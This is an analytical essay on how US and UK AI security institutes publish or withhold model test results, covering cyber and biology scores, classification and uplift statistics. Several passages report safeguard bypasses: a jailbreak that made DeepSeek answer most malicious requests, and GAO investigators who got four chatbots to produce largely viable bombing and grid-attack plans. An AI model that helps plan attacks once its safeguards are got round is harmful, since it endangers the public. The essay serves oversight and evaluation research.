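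The White House had already intervened in what the institute told the public. In May, the Commerce Department took down its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the link led to an error page and later to the institute's website. Reuters got no explanation for the removal. The Journal's sources said that White House officials had ordered it while they finished the executive order.

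### What the institute published after the halt

The Associated Press was too sweeping when it reported in November, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The institute's last assessment before the reported halt, of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, appeared on 1 May 2026. Its 21-page assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, is dated 8 July. That assessment also gives a stock market value for the model's developer as of 17 July, so unless one of the dates is a slip, the text was still changing more than a week later. A joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute followed on 23 July. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and, under the institute's newest name, guidance on handling incidents.

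These assessments all concern Chinese models that their developers let anyone download or had announced that they would. The halt may therefore apply only to models that American developers give the institute access to. If so, it stopped reports that were already rare, since the two detailed ones on American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, date from late 2024.

The US institute was apparently still testing American frontier models in July, according to two sources cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer also reported that the institute seemed to have tested Anthropic's Mythos or Fable days before the June export controls took both offline. If that is right, the US government has results on a model it considered dangerous enough to restrict, and the institute has published none of them. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to the UK institute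 in the developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, but none credited to the US institute.

CAISI published some results on American models despite the halt. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model with three named American ones on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The institute ran the American models with some safeguards turned off, so these figures are close to what a security agency would want to know about them.

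Two weeks later, the assessment of Kimi K3 was less specific. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the assessment did not name. Readers can tell from the average how far behind the Chinese model is, but not what any particular American model can do. The testers may have included a model that its developer had not yet released, or officials may have become more cautious.

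The GLM-5.2 assessment reports how often models answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 refused less often than the American models. The institute kept the questions private and did not grade whether the answers were correct, so readers cannot tell whether GLM-5.2's answers would help anyone.

### The letters from Congress

Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June, before the August date the Associated Press gives for the questions from Congress. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he agreed with the administration's aim of securing critical systems, but argued that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible".

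On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to several officials, including Cairncross, to ask how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The same format would suit the institute's reports, with the overall result published and the hazardous detail in the annex.

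On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for blocking the institute's assessments (Khanna, 2026). He asked for an answer by 1 September, but no reply appears to be public.

Khanna's main complaint was narrower. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the institute to study whether Chinese models repeat party propaganda and to publish the results "as appropriate", but the latest assessments reportedly left this out. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on it. The omission probably wasn't for safety, because knowing that a chatbot repeats propaganda doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. The institute may have dropped the test to save time, or officials may have found the subject awkward. We therefore can't assume that whatever the government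 leaves out is hazardous.

### The fear of political control

The institute has no permanent director to defend its findings, and it now reportedly answers informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, according to the Associated Press. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

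The critics are right that there is a conflict of interest, because an administration that wants American companies to lead the world in AI has a reason to dislike a report that one of their products is dangerous. An informal reporting line makes any interference harder to detect, since there may be no written order. But there is no public evidence that officials have changed the wording of a finding.

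The government kept publishing assessments of Chinese models but not of American ones. This is consistent with political bias, but also with an ordinary concern for secrecy. Anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, so publishing the government's results reveals little, whereas only a few organisations can test an unreleased American model.

Cairncross's office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, and in October it refused to release the documents on the testing framework, according to The Information. The refusal is on the record, but the accounts of the request to the companies and of the publication halt come from unnamed sources.

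An earlier case suggests that agency staff may withhold findings without being ordered to. In October 2024, NIST helped run a two-day exercise in which outside researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, for instance by leaking personal data. WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had completed a report on the exercise towards the end of the Biden administration but never released it. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, it was one of several AI documents that NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. Secrecy is a poor explanation, since dozens of outsiders had taken part in the exercise. The exercise did not measure biological or chemical uplift, so the report's absence is not evidence about that risk.

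### Classified tests

The June order's classified cyber benchmark created another way for the government to withhold a finding. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were assigned to develop it, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The NSA's director also decides when the government should share assessments with developers and researchers, according to Budd's letter.

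Under the general US rules, people can read a classified result only if they have a security clearance and need the information for their work. A developer whose staff lack clearances might therefore learn only that its model had crossed the threshold, not which tasks it had completed. Outside researchers would normally see nothing, so they could not check whether the test was any good.

US rules also make officials more likely to classify a serious finding than a mild one. Under a 2009 executive order, they may classify information only if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. A report that a model can hack into power stations plausibly meets that standard, while a report that the model failed every test usually doesn't.

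A numerical example shows what this does to the public record. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose that government testers produce 20 findings, of which 5 are serious and 15 are mild. Officials classify 4 of the serious ones and 3 of the mild ones. The public then sees 1 serious finding and 12 mild ones:

True share of serious findings: 5 / 20 = 25%

Published share: 1 / 13 ≈ 8%

All the published findings in this example are accurate, but a reader who assumed they were typical would underestimate the danger by a factor of about three.

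The distortion would be smaller if officials classified results regardless of how serious they were. A report that reveals classified test questions is normally classified too, even if the model did badly. If this applies to the NSA's whole benchmark, mild and serious results will both stay secret, and readers will be able to infer little about a score from its absence.

Governments also have reasons to publish alarming results. Banks and utilities can't prepare for an attack they haven't heard of. The UK institute quickly published its results on Mythos Preview, and the US government published the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But the June order lets officials warn "trusted partners" privately by giving them a model early, and once the most important defenders know about a danger, officials have less need to publish it.

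### What the UK institute withholds

In February 2024, the UK institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It would publish selected results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Proprietary information is mainly the developer's concern and national security the government's, but the institute doesn't promise in the policy to tell readers which restriction it has applied.

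The main justification for secrecy in biology and chemistry is information hazard, the risk that true information will help someone cause harm. A full report of an uplift study might name the model, describe the laboratory task and explain where novices got stuck without help. An attacker could learn from it which model to ask and what to ask about. In cybersecurity, a company can often repair a flaw before testers describe it in public, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. Nobody can repair a biological weakness that way, so waiting a few months does not make the details safe.

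Information hazard is a better reason to remove details than to publish nothing. If the institute found that 15% of novices succeeded with a model and 10% with a web browser, it could publish those figures, the number of participants and the state of the safeguards while keeping the task secret. An attacker would still learn that the model was worth trying. This matters most for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies already in circulation. It matters less for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can block the dangerous requests before the report appears.

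The institute does publish some results in these fields. In May 2024 it released chemistry and biology scores for five models without naming them. A few months later it left its biology findings out of the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Naming the model may have made the difference, since an attacker can't tell from an anonymous score which product to use, but the institute has not said so.

UK AISI can also release results late. In July 2026, it published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro alongside results from what it called "internal testing conducted in 2025". At least some of its findings had evidently stayed inside the government for months. Their release suggests that danger was not the only reason for the delay, and staff may have had no occasion to write them up sooner.

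There is no sign that British ministers have ordered a general halt like the American one. But the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. British freedom-of-information law almost entirely exempts material that comes from or relates to GCHQ, so an outsider who asked for the results of joint cyber work would probably get nothing, even if the results were harmless.

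### Government clearance or developer review?

When a result is missing, an outsider usually can't tell whether a developer objected or the government withheld it. Some clues can help:

- The developer played no part in the test. The US institute downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the Chinese company had no obvious chance to review the draft. Anything missing about GLM-5.2 is probably the choice of the institute or its government.
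- One government publishes and the other doesn't, as with the biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That points to a decision by the government that stayed silent.
- The developer publishes the finding itself. If a system card describes a result that the institute has never released, the developer had no strong objection to the public knowing it. The government may have blocked a separate report, or nobody may have written one.
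- The gap covers one subject or one company. If biology results disappear for every developer at once, a government policy is the natural explanation. If they disappear for one company while its rivals' results still appear, that company may have objected.
- The timing matches an official decision. The reported American halt came a week after the June order, with no known complaint from a developer.
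- Officials give a legal reason. In the US, a refusal to release records may cite the exemption for classified information, which points to the government, or the one for confidential commercial information, which points to the developer. Officials often cite several exemptions together, as they did for the testing framework.

These clues don't explain why the Kimi K3 assessment didn't name the American models. Moonshot AI had no say over how the institutes described its competitors, but the American developers might have asked for anonymity. The two governments issued the assessment jointly, so readers can't compare a British version with an American one. The institute had named three American models in a similar comparison that month, which suggests it has no fixed rule against naming them.

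## What has been published, and how does it compare with tests that needed no permission?

By 5 May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, but it appears to have published only five detailed reports. The UK institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 and had published something about most of them, usually without saying which model was which. Both governments have also tested models without asking the developer. Comparing the two kinds of test gives some idea of how needing permission affects what the public learns.

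### The public record

The table lists the institutes' main publications on particular models, followed by two cases where nothing has been published. It leaves out the UK institute's 2026 reports on cheating, sabotage and its own security incident, which each cover several models.

| Model | Institute | Published | Domains tested | Domains reported | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unnamed models | UK | May 2024 | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards | All four | Anonymised results |
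| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US and UK | Nov 2024 | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | US: all four. UK: all but biology | Named report |
| o1 | US and UK | Dec 2024 | Biology, cyber, software and AI development | US: all three. UK: all but biology | Named report |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | US and UK | Sept 2025 | At least those reported | Security flaws, biological safeguards | Developer's blog post |
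| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK | Sept 2025 | At least those reported | Behaviour | Statement in system card |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | US | Sept 2025 | At least those reported | Cyber, software, science, maths, security, censorship | Named report |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | US | Dec 2025 | At least those reported | Cyber, software, science, maths, censorship | Named report |
| More than 30 models | UK | Dec 2025 | At least those reported | Chemistry and biology, cyber, autonomy, safeguards, others | Anonymised aggregate |
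| Claude Mythos Preview | UK | Apr and May 2026 | At least those reported | Cyber | Named reports |
| GPT-5.5 | UK | Spring 2026 | At least those reported | Cyber | Named report |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US | May 2026 | At least those reported | Cyber, software, science, maths, abstract reasoning | Named report |
| GLM-5.2 | US | July 2026 | At least those reported | Cyber, software, science, maths, agent security, safeguards | Named report |
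| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK | July 2026 | At least those reported | Cyber | Named report |
| Kimi K3 | US and UK | July 2026 | At least those reported | Cyber | Named report |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK | Sept 2026 | At least those reported | Simulated attacks | Named report |
| Models still unreleased in May 2026 | US | – | Unknown | None known | Nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK | – | None before release | None known | Nothing |

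Only the two joint reports that US AISI and UK AISI published in 2024 list a domain that an institute tested but omit the findings. UK AISI kept its biology findings out of the *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and its biology findings on o1 were also missing from the joint report a month later. The missing results may have gone into the anonymised aggregate of December 2025, but they don't appear to be public under either model's name.

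For most of the other rows, outsiders know an institute tested a domain only because it published the results. If the UK institute had tested GPT-5.5 in biology without disclosing it, that row would look the same.

### Why the counts are not a suppression rate

Five reports from 40 evaluations is 12.5%, but it would be a mistake to conclude that somebody suppressed the other 87.5%. The two numbers count different things. NIST did not define an evaluation, so the 40 could include several tests of one model, such as an early snapshot and the finished version. A report, on the other hand, can cover many models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. The five reports together name 18 models, including those that appear only for comparison, and CAISI drew on results from 35 models for a single chart in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The published share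 could therefore be any of these:

Reports: 5 / 40 ≈ 13%

Models named: 18 / 40 = 45%

Models in the chart: 35 / 40 ≈ 88%

None of these is the true figure, because the 40 are evaluations and not models.

Calculating a suppression rate would require knowing how many findings staff wanted to publish but someone blocked. Staff may not have wanted to publish anything from many of the evaluations. They may have run some to help a developer fix a weakness before launch, or repeated an old test to check a new tool. Some of the 40 evaluations involved unreleased models, and a report on one of those would reveal a product that its developer had not announced and might still cancel.

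The White House's reported halt on publication can't explain the gap either, because it came a month after NIST gave its count. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* quotes a former NIST employee who said it was already "very difficult" to release similar studies under President Biden.

The British count has the same problem. By December 2025 the UK institute had issued detailed reports in its name on only two of the more than 30 models it had tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, or less than 7%. But its first trends report, published that month, draws on evaluations of more than 30 models since November 2023 and presents the results in aggregate, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Counting that report, the institute had published something about nearly every model it had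 tested, and the main thing missing was the models' names.

Results were also slow to appear. In May 2024, UK AISI's chair wrote in its *Fourth progress report* that the institute had already tested a frontier model before release and would share more "in due course". The first report to name the model tested came six months later and covered a different model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic did not release until October.

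### Named cyber results, unnamed biology results

At first the UK institute withheld the names of the models it tested. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) identifies its five models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. They answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several solved cyber challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell whether the institute had the latest versions.

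The institute tested models that were already publicly available, so it probably did not need a developer's permission. It still withheld the models' names, both for biology and for cyber results that looked harmless, so danger can't be the whole explanation. A new institute hoping for access to unreleased models may not have wanted to start by publicly ranking the companies' products.

By 2026 the institute was naming models in its cyber reports. It published the results for Mythos Preview and an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Digital Watch covered in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute used 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, and reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. A bank's security team can use these reports to learn what each model can do and how different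 developers' models compare.

Biology and chemistry did not change in the same way. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the milestones without attaching them to models: models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, on writing laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting experiments. In a summary, UK AISI gives the experts' own scores as 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first matched the experts in 2024 and now exceed them by up to 60%, according to UK AISI. Read as a ratio, and applied to biology, where the lead is larger, this puts the best model at

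1.6 × 38% ≈ 61%.

Without a name, a reader can't find out whether that model is on general sale, whether its safeguards would block the questions or whether anyone can download it. The institute's main chart also plots only the best score so far in each domain, so it would omit a developer's model that came second, even if that model was nearly as capable as the leader and much worse protected. The aggregate is more useful for forecasting AI as a whole, since a forecaster needs roughly the best score over time.

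The cyber results in the trends report are as anonymous as the biology results, but the institute also publishes separate cyber reports with names, which defenders can act on. There seem to be no equivalent reports for biology.

A government can publish biology results for a named model, as the US institute did twice in 2024. On multiple-choice research questions, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as other models and, in most instances, much worse than human experts. When staff gave it software for analysing biological data, it sometimes beat the experts. Specialists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped the institute test o1, which also performed about as well as other models. The same kind of software helped o1 most with questions on DNA and protein sequences.

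These results were fairly mild and the test involved no laboratory work, which would have made them easier to publish. The US institute does not appear to have published a comparable biology test since. Its later reports include scores for "natural sciences", but these come from graduate-level multiple-choice questions and from olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90% on the multiple-choice questions and GPT-5.5 got 96%. Neither figure is much evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

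### Chinese models that anyone can download

A developer has little control over who tests an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run a copy. The US institute ran its own copies of the DeepSeek and GLM models and sent no queries to the Chinese companies.

The resulting reports are blunt and specific. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on the American models. CAISI's December report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking includes a measure of how closely the model follows Communist Party talking points in four languages.

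CAISI also contradicted DeepSeek's account of its own model, V4 Pro. DeepSeek's figures put the model about two months behind American models. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months, using some tests that are not public and that DeepSeek had not chosen. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the result. Readers have no such assurance when a developer summarises a government's tests of the developer's own model.

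UK AISI published similar detail about its July 2026 tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on simulated networks and on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute concluded that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months in cyber, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

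CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat much of this work, because the model and some of the tests are public. Outsiders could not check scores this way for an unreleased model or for an American model with its filters switched off.

The two institutes could not simply download Kimi K3, because they published their assessment a week after its release and a few days before the weights were due. NIST wrote that the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They still reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 exploit tasks, it never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the American models did so in 20 on average.

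Even these reports depended partly on American developers, who presumably supplied the less protected models that the US institute compared with GLM-5.2. Without their cooperation, the institute could still have tested GLM-5.2, but it would have been harder to estimate how far GLM-5.2 was behind American models.

Needing a developer's permission does not seem to delay the reports that do come out. Reports on models tested without permission came out 7 days after release for Kimi K3, 22 for GLM-5.2 (going by the cover date) and 36 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Where developers gave testers access before release, reports came out 6 days after announcement for Mythos Preview, 13 days after release for o1 and 28 days after release for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But early access let testers start sooner, and these figures would not include a report that a developer had delayed indefinitely.

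None of the open-weight reports contains a score for how much a model knows about making biological or chemical weapons. The UK institute warns that its post covers only cyber abilities and that readers can't infer anything about other abilities from it. The US institute asked GLM-5.2 biology questions only to test the model's safeguards.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, went further and tested American products without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked it how people might misuse commercial AI. GAO's report is dated 16 October 2026 and came out on 18 November, according to MeriTalk (2026).

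GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used platforms: Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. It randomly assigned two of them to a bombing meant to kill many people and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. In spring 2026, investigators posing as ordinary users tried to get each platform to help plan its assigned attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

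The safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past them and had usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. They checked the plans with research, site visits and outside experts. GAO director Kevin Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*).

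GAO called the plans "largely viable", but they had mistakes. One plan had roads in the wrong place, and another did not account for high walls that would have hidden the target, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). GAO did not test every instruction or claim that an attack would have succeeded.

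In its published findings, GAO labelled the platforms A to D, did not reveal which one produced which plan, and withheld its prompts and its methods of getting past the safeguards. Walsh told Cybernews there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research. Although GAO had no access agreement to protect, it withheld much the same details as the UK institute did in May 2024.

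GAO also printed letters from all four companies. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* dates the letters from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to October, so those companies had evidently seen at least the findings before publication. Readers can judge the objections, which they can't do when a developer comments on a draft in private.

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful material by lying about why they wanted it, but said it could not verify the findings. It also objected that GAO had no baseline without AI and so had not measured uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four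 Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. This objection is serious because the investigators did draw on outside sources and their own experience when they put the plans together. OpenAI also took the requests behind 325 responses, reran them on the newer GPT-6 Astra, and said that this model generally refused more of them. GAO did not verify that result. Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it had improved its safeguards since then and that GAO's paid American accounts counted as lower-risk than free or foreign ones.

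GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the platforms. Four successes in four tests sounds conclusive, but if one treats the tests as independent attempts with the same chance of success, p, the lowest rate that they leave plausible is

p⁴ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.47.

It is about 22% for either scenario alone, with two successes in two tests. GAO's staff may also have been better at the task than an ordinary user.

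GAO's test had no group that used only web search, so nobody can say how much the chatbots helped. Cybernews wrote that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, which may well be true, but GAO did not time anyone doing the work without them. The test also involved neither biology nor hacking, so it can't fill the gaps in the institutes' record on biological misuse or be compared with their cyber scores.

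### What the comparison shows about consent

The UK institute's July report on open-weight models comes closest to a fair comparison. The institute gave the same cyber tasks to models it could download and to closed American models, and it named both. OpenAI and Anthropic's control over access evidently did not prevent this, but the closed models had been on sale for months, so the two companies had little reason to object.

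The institutes have published no biology scores for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though the developers of those models could not object. This suggests that developers' objections are not the main reason biology scores are missing. The institutes may have decided not to run such tests, or their governments may have held the results back. American developers could still be blocking biology findings too, since a result that needs two approvals stays unpublished if either is missing.

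GAO's main finding was also less new than the coverage suggested. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI had reported that testers could routinely get around the safeguards of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had given them access to. By December 2025, the UK institute had found the same weakness in every model it had tested, according to MLex. The need for developers' consent did not keep this conclusion from the public. GAO added concrete plans that a senator could describe to reporters, and it got them from products with their ordinary protections on.

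These comparisons are rough because the tests differ in more than consent. The Chinese models were several months behind the best American ones, so their results were less likely to alarm anyone. The testers' access also differed. The US institute had complete copies of the DeepSeek and GLM models and sometimes gets American models with their safeguards removed, while GAO had consumer accounts. Any of these factors could explain a difference in findings.

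Political interests may matter most. The administration's AI Action Plan directs the US institute to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the first DeepSeek report to announce that "American AI dominates". The administration had no similar reason to publicise the weaknesses of American products. GAO answers to Congress, and the senator who asked for its report wants new laws on AI safety. The UK institute will need OpenAI and Anthropic to give it access to their next models, but it can download the next GLM model even if the developer disliked the last report.

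An institute could measure the effect of consent more directly by testing one American model twice with the same questions, first on a copy lent by the developer and later through an ordinary customer account. It would have to commit in advance to publishing the second set of results and listing any domain it left out of the first. The model would refuse more questions in the second test, so that test could not replace the first as a measure of what the model can do. But the developer would have no agreement entitling it to review the second set of results, and readers could check whether the first report omitted anything in the second.

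## What does a narrowed finding establish about uplift?

The joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the US institute's biology scores but not the UK institute's findings. The published scores don't support the conclusion that the model was too weak in biology to help anyone misuse it, though readers could easily have drawn it. The UK institute's later publications give some reason to doubt that conclusion.

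### The published half

The US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. The benchmark's creators had tested PhD-level experts on it, so the institute could compare the model with people. The institute's main results cover five of the eight question types, or 1,166 questions.

Sonnet scored well below the experts on interpreting scientific figures, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and planning how to join pieces of DNA (cloning). It roughly matched them on reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences it scored slightly above them, but only when it could write programs and use biology software. The same tools had no clear effect on its cloning score. That score is imprecise because there were only 33 cloning questions. A score of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 67%.

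The comparison with other models is more useful. US AISI and UK AISI described Sonnet's scores as comparable to those of three other models, two of which had been publicly available for months. So Sonnet probably added little to the help people could already get from AI for this kind of work.

The scores still don't measure uplift, because the test didn't involve people using the model. Comparing a model with experts can also be misleading. In an invented example, experts get 70% on a test, novices with a web browser get 30%, and a model gets 50%. The model scores well below the experts but could help the novices a lot. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that studies of people doing laboratory work could give a better indication of real effects. They also noted that the test covered ordinary research tasks, not knowledge of biological weapons.

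### The missing half

The institutes gave no reason for the UK omission. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted it on the day the report came out, but did not explain it either. Several explanations remain open:

- The model did alarmingly well, and a published score would have told attackers which product to use.
- The results would have revealed something about sensitive test questions, however well or badly the model did.
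- The institute had a general rule against publishing biology results under a model's name.
- Staff had not finished the analysis, or did not trust it enough to publish.
- Anthropic objected.

The omission would be evidence that the model is dangerous only if an alarming score was the reason for it. The other explanations fit a weak model as well as a strong one. The institute also left its biology findings out of its report on OpenAI's o1 a month later. This favours a general rule as the explanation, because an objection from Anthropic would not explain the second omission.

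UK AISI published an anonymised trends report in December 2025, and its dates give some idea of what the institute had withheld. Models overtook experts on the institute's open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024 and at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and they first wrote feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024. Sonnet may not have been the first model to reach any of these milestones, but the American test had found it comparable to other leading models. The unpublished British scores were therefore probably higher, relative to experts, than most of the published American ones.

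Both sets of results could be right, because the tests used different questions and different experts. But people who saw only the American results in November 2024 would have thought that leading models were still behind experts on most of this work, although models had been ahead on the British questions for about ten months.

### Six questions to ask

Readers can see how much a finding has been narrowed by asking six questions about it. For the Sonnet biology scores, the answers are:

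- Which version of the model? The institutes tested it before release and warned that an updated version might give different results.
- Which safeguards were on? The institutes did not specify this for the biology test. It matters little for harmless research questions, but would matter a lot for questions about weapons.
- Who was the user? There was none, since the model answered by itself.
- What was the comparison? The institute compared the model with experts and three other models. It had no group of novices, with or without AI.
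- Which domains are missing? The report leaves out the British biology findings, knowledge of biological weapons and all of chemistry.
- Is the result a lower bound or an estimate? It is closer to a lower bound on ability, because the US institute expected better tools to raise the scores. But a model can also answer multiple-choice questions by eliminating wrong options, which makes it look more knowledgeable than it is.

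A lower bound on a model's ability isn't a lower bound on uplift, because users may fail to get the model's best work out of it. An uplift study gives an estimate with an uncertainty interval, and a government worried about misuse may care more about the top of that interval than the estimate itself.

### What the stock phrases mean

The institutes described the Sonnet report as a "partial assessment". In December 2025, UK AISI presented "a subset of our findings so far" in chemistry and biology, and kept the details of high-risk tasks secret. Readers can't tell from either phrase how the institutes chose what to include, so the published results may be the milder ones.

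"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence and doesn't give a probability. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. A company that put the chance at 3% and one that put it at 60% could both have said this. METR (2026) explains that companies had been able to cite, as evidence of safety, biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts, but the models then overtook the experts on most of them. Losing that evidence is less alarming than finding direct evidence of danger.

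"Outperforms reference models" and "outperforms experts" compare scores on a particular test. UK AISI reported in 2025 that the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions, so the best models got roughly

1.9 × 44% ≈ 84%.

But these were written questions, and nobody had to rescue an actual experiment.

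Users may also fail to draw on much of a model's ability. On the Virology Capabilities Test, another set of troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. The novices had older models, which explains part of the gap. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the source of the novices' score, also found that models working alone often beat novices who had AI help.

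Ratios cause a different problem. UK AISI reported that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* turned this into "almost five times more likely". But odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the effect on the success rate depends on where it started:

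From 10%, it would rise to 34%, or 3.4 times as likely.

From 50%, it would rise to 82%, or 1.6 times as likely.

UK AISI published the ratio without the starting rate. Transformer also wrote that the institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory, but the institute had described checking only selected protocols there. Writing a feasible protocol is a different skill from carrying it out.

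### "No significant difference" in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do this kind of work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety but not technique. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off.

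Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed it (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The researchers reported "no significant difference". The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, the ends of that interval are

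0.24 × 6.6% ≈ 1.6%

2.62 × 6.6% ≈ 17%.

The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to under 2%, or raising it to 17%.

The interval is so wide because few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

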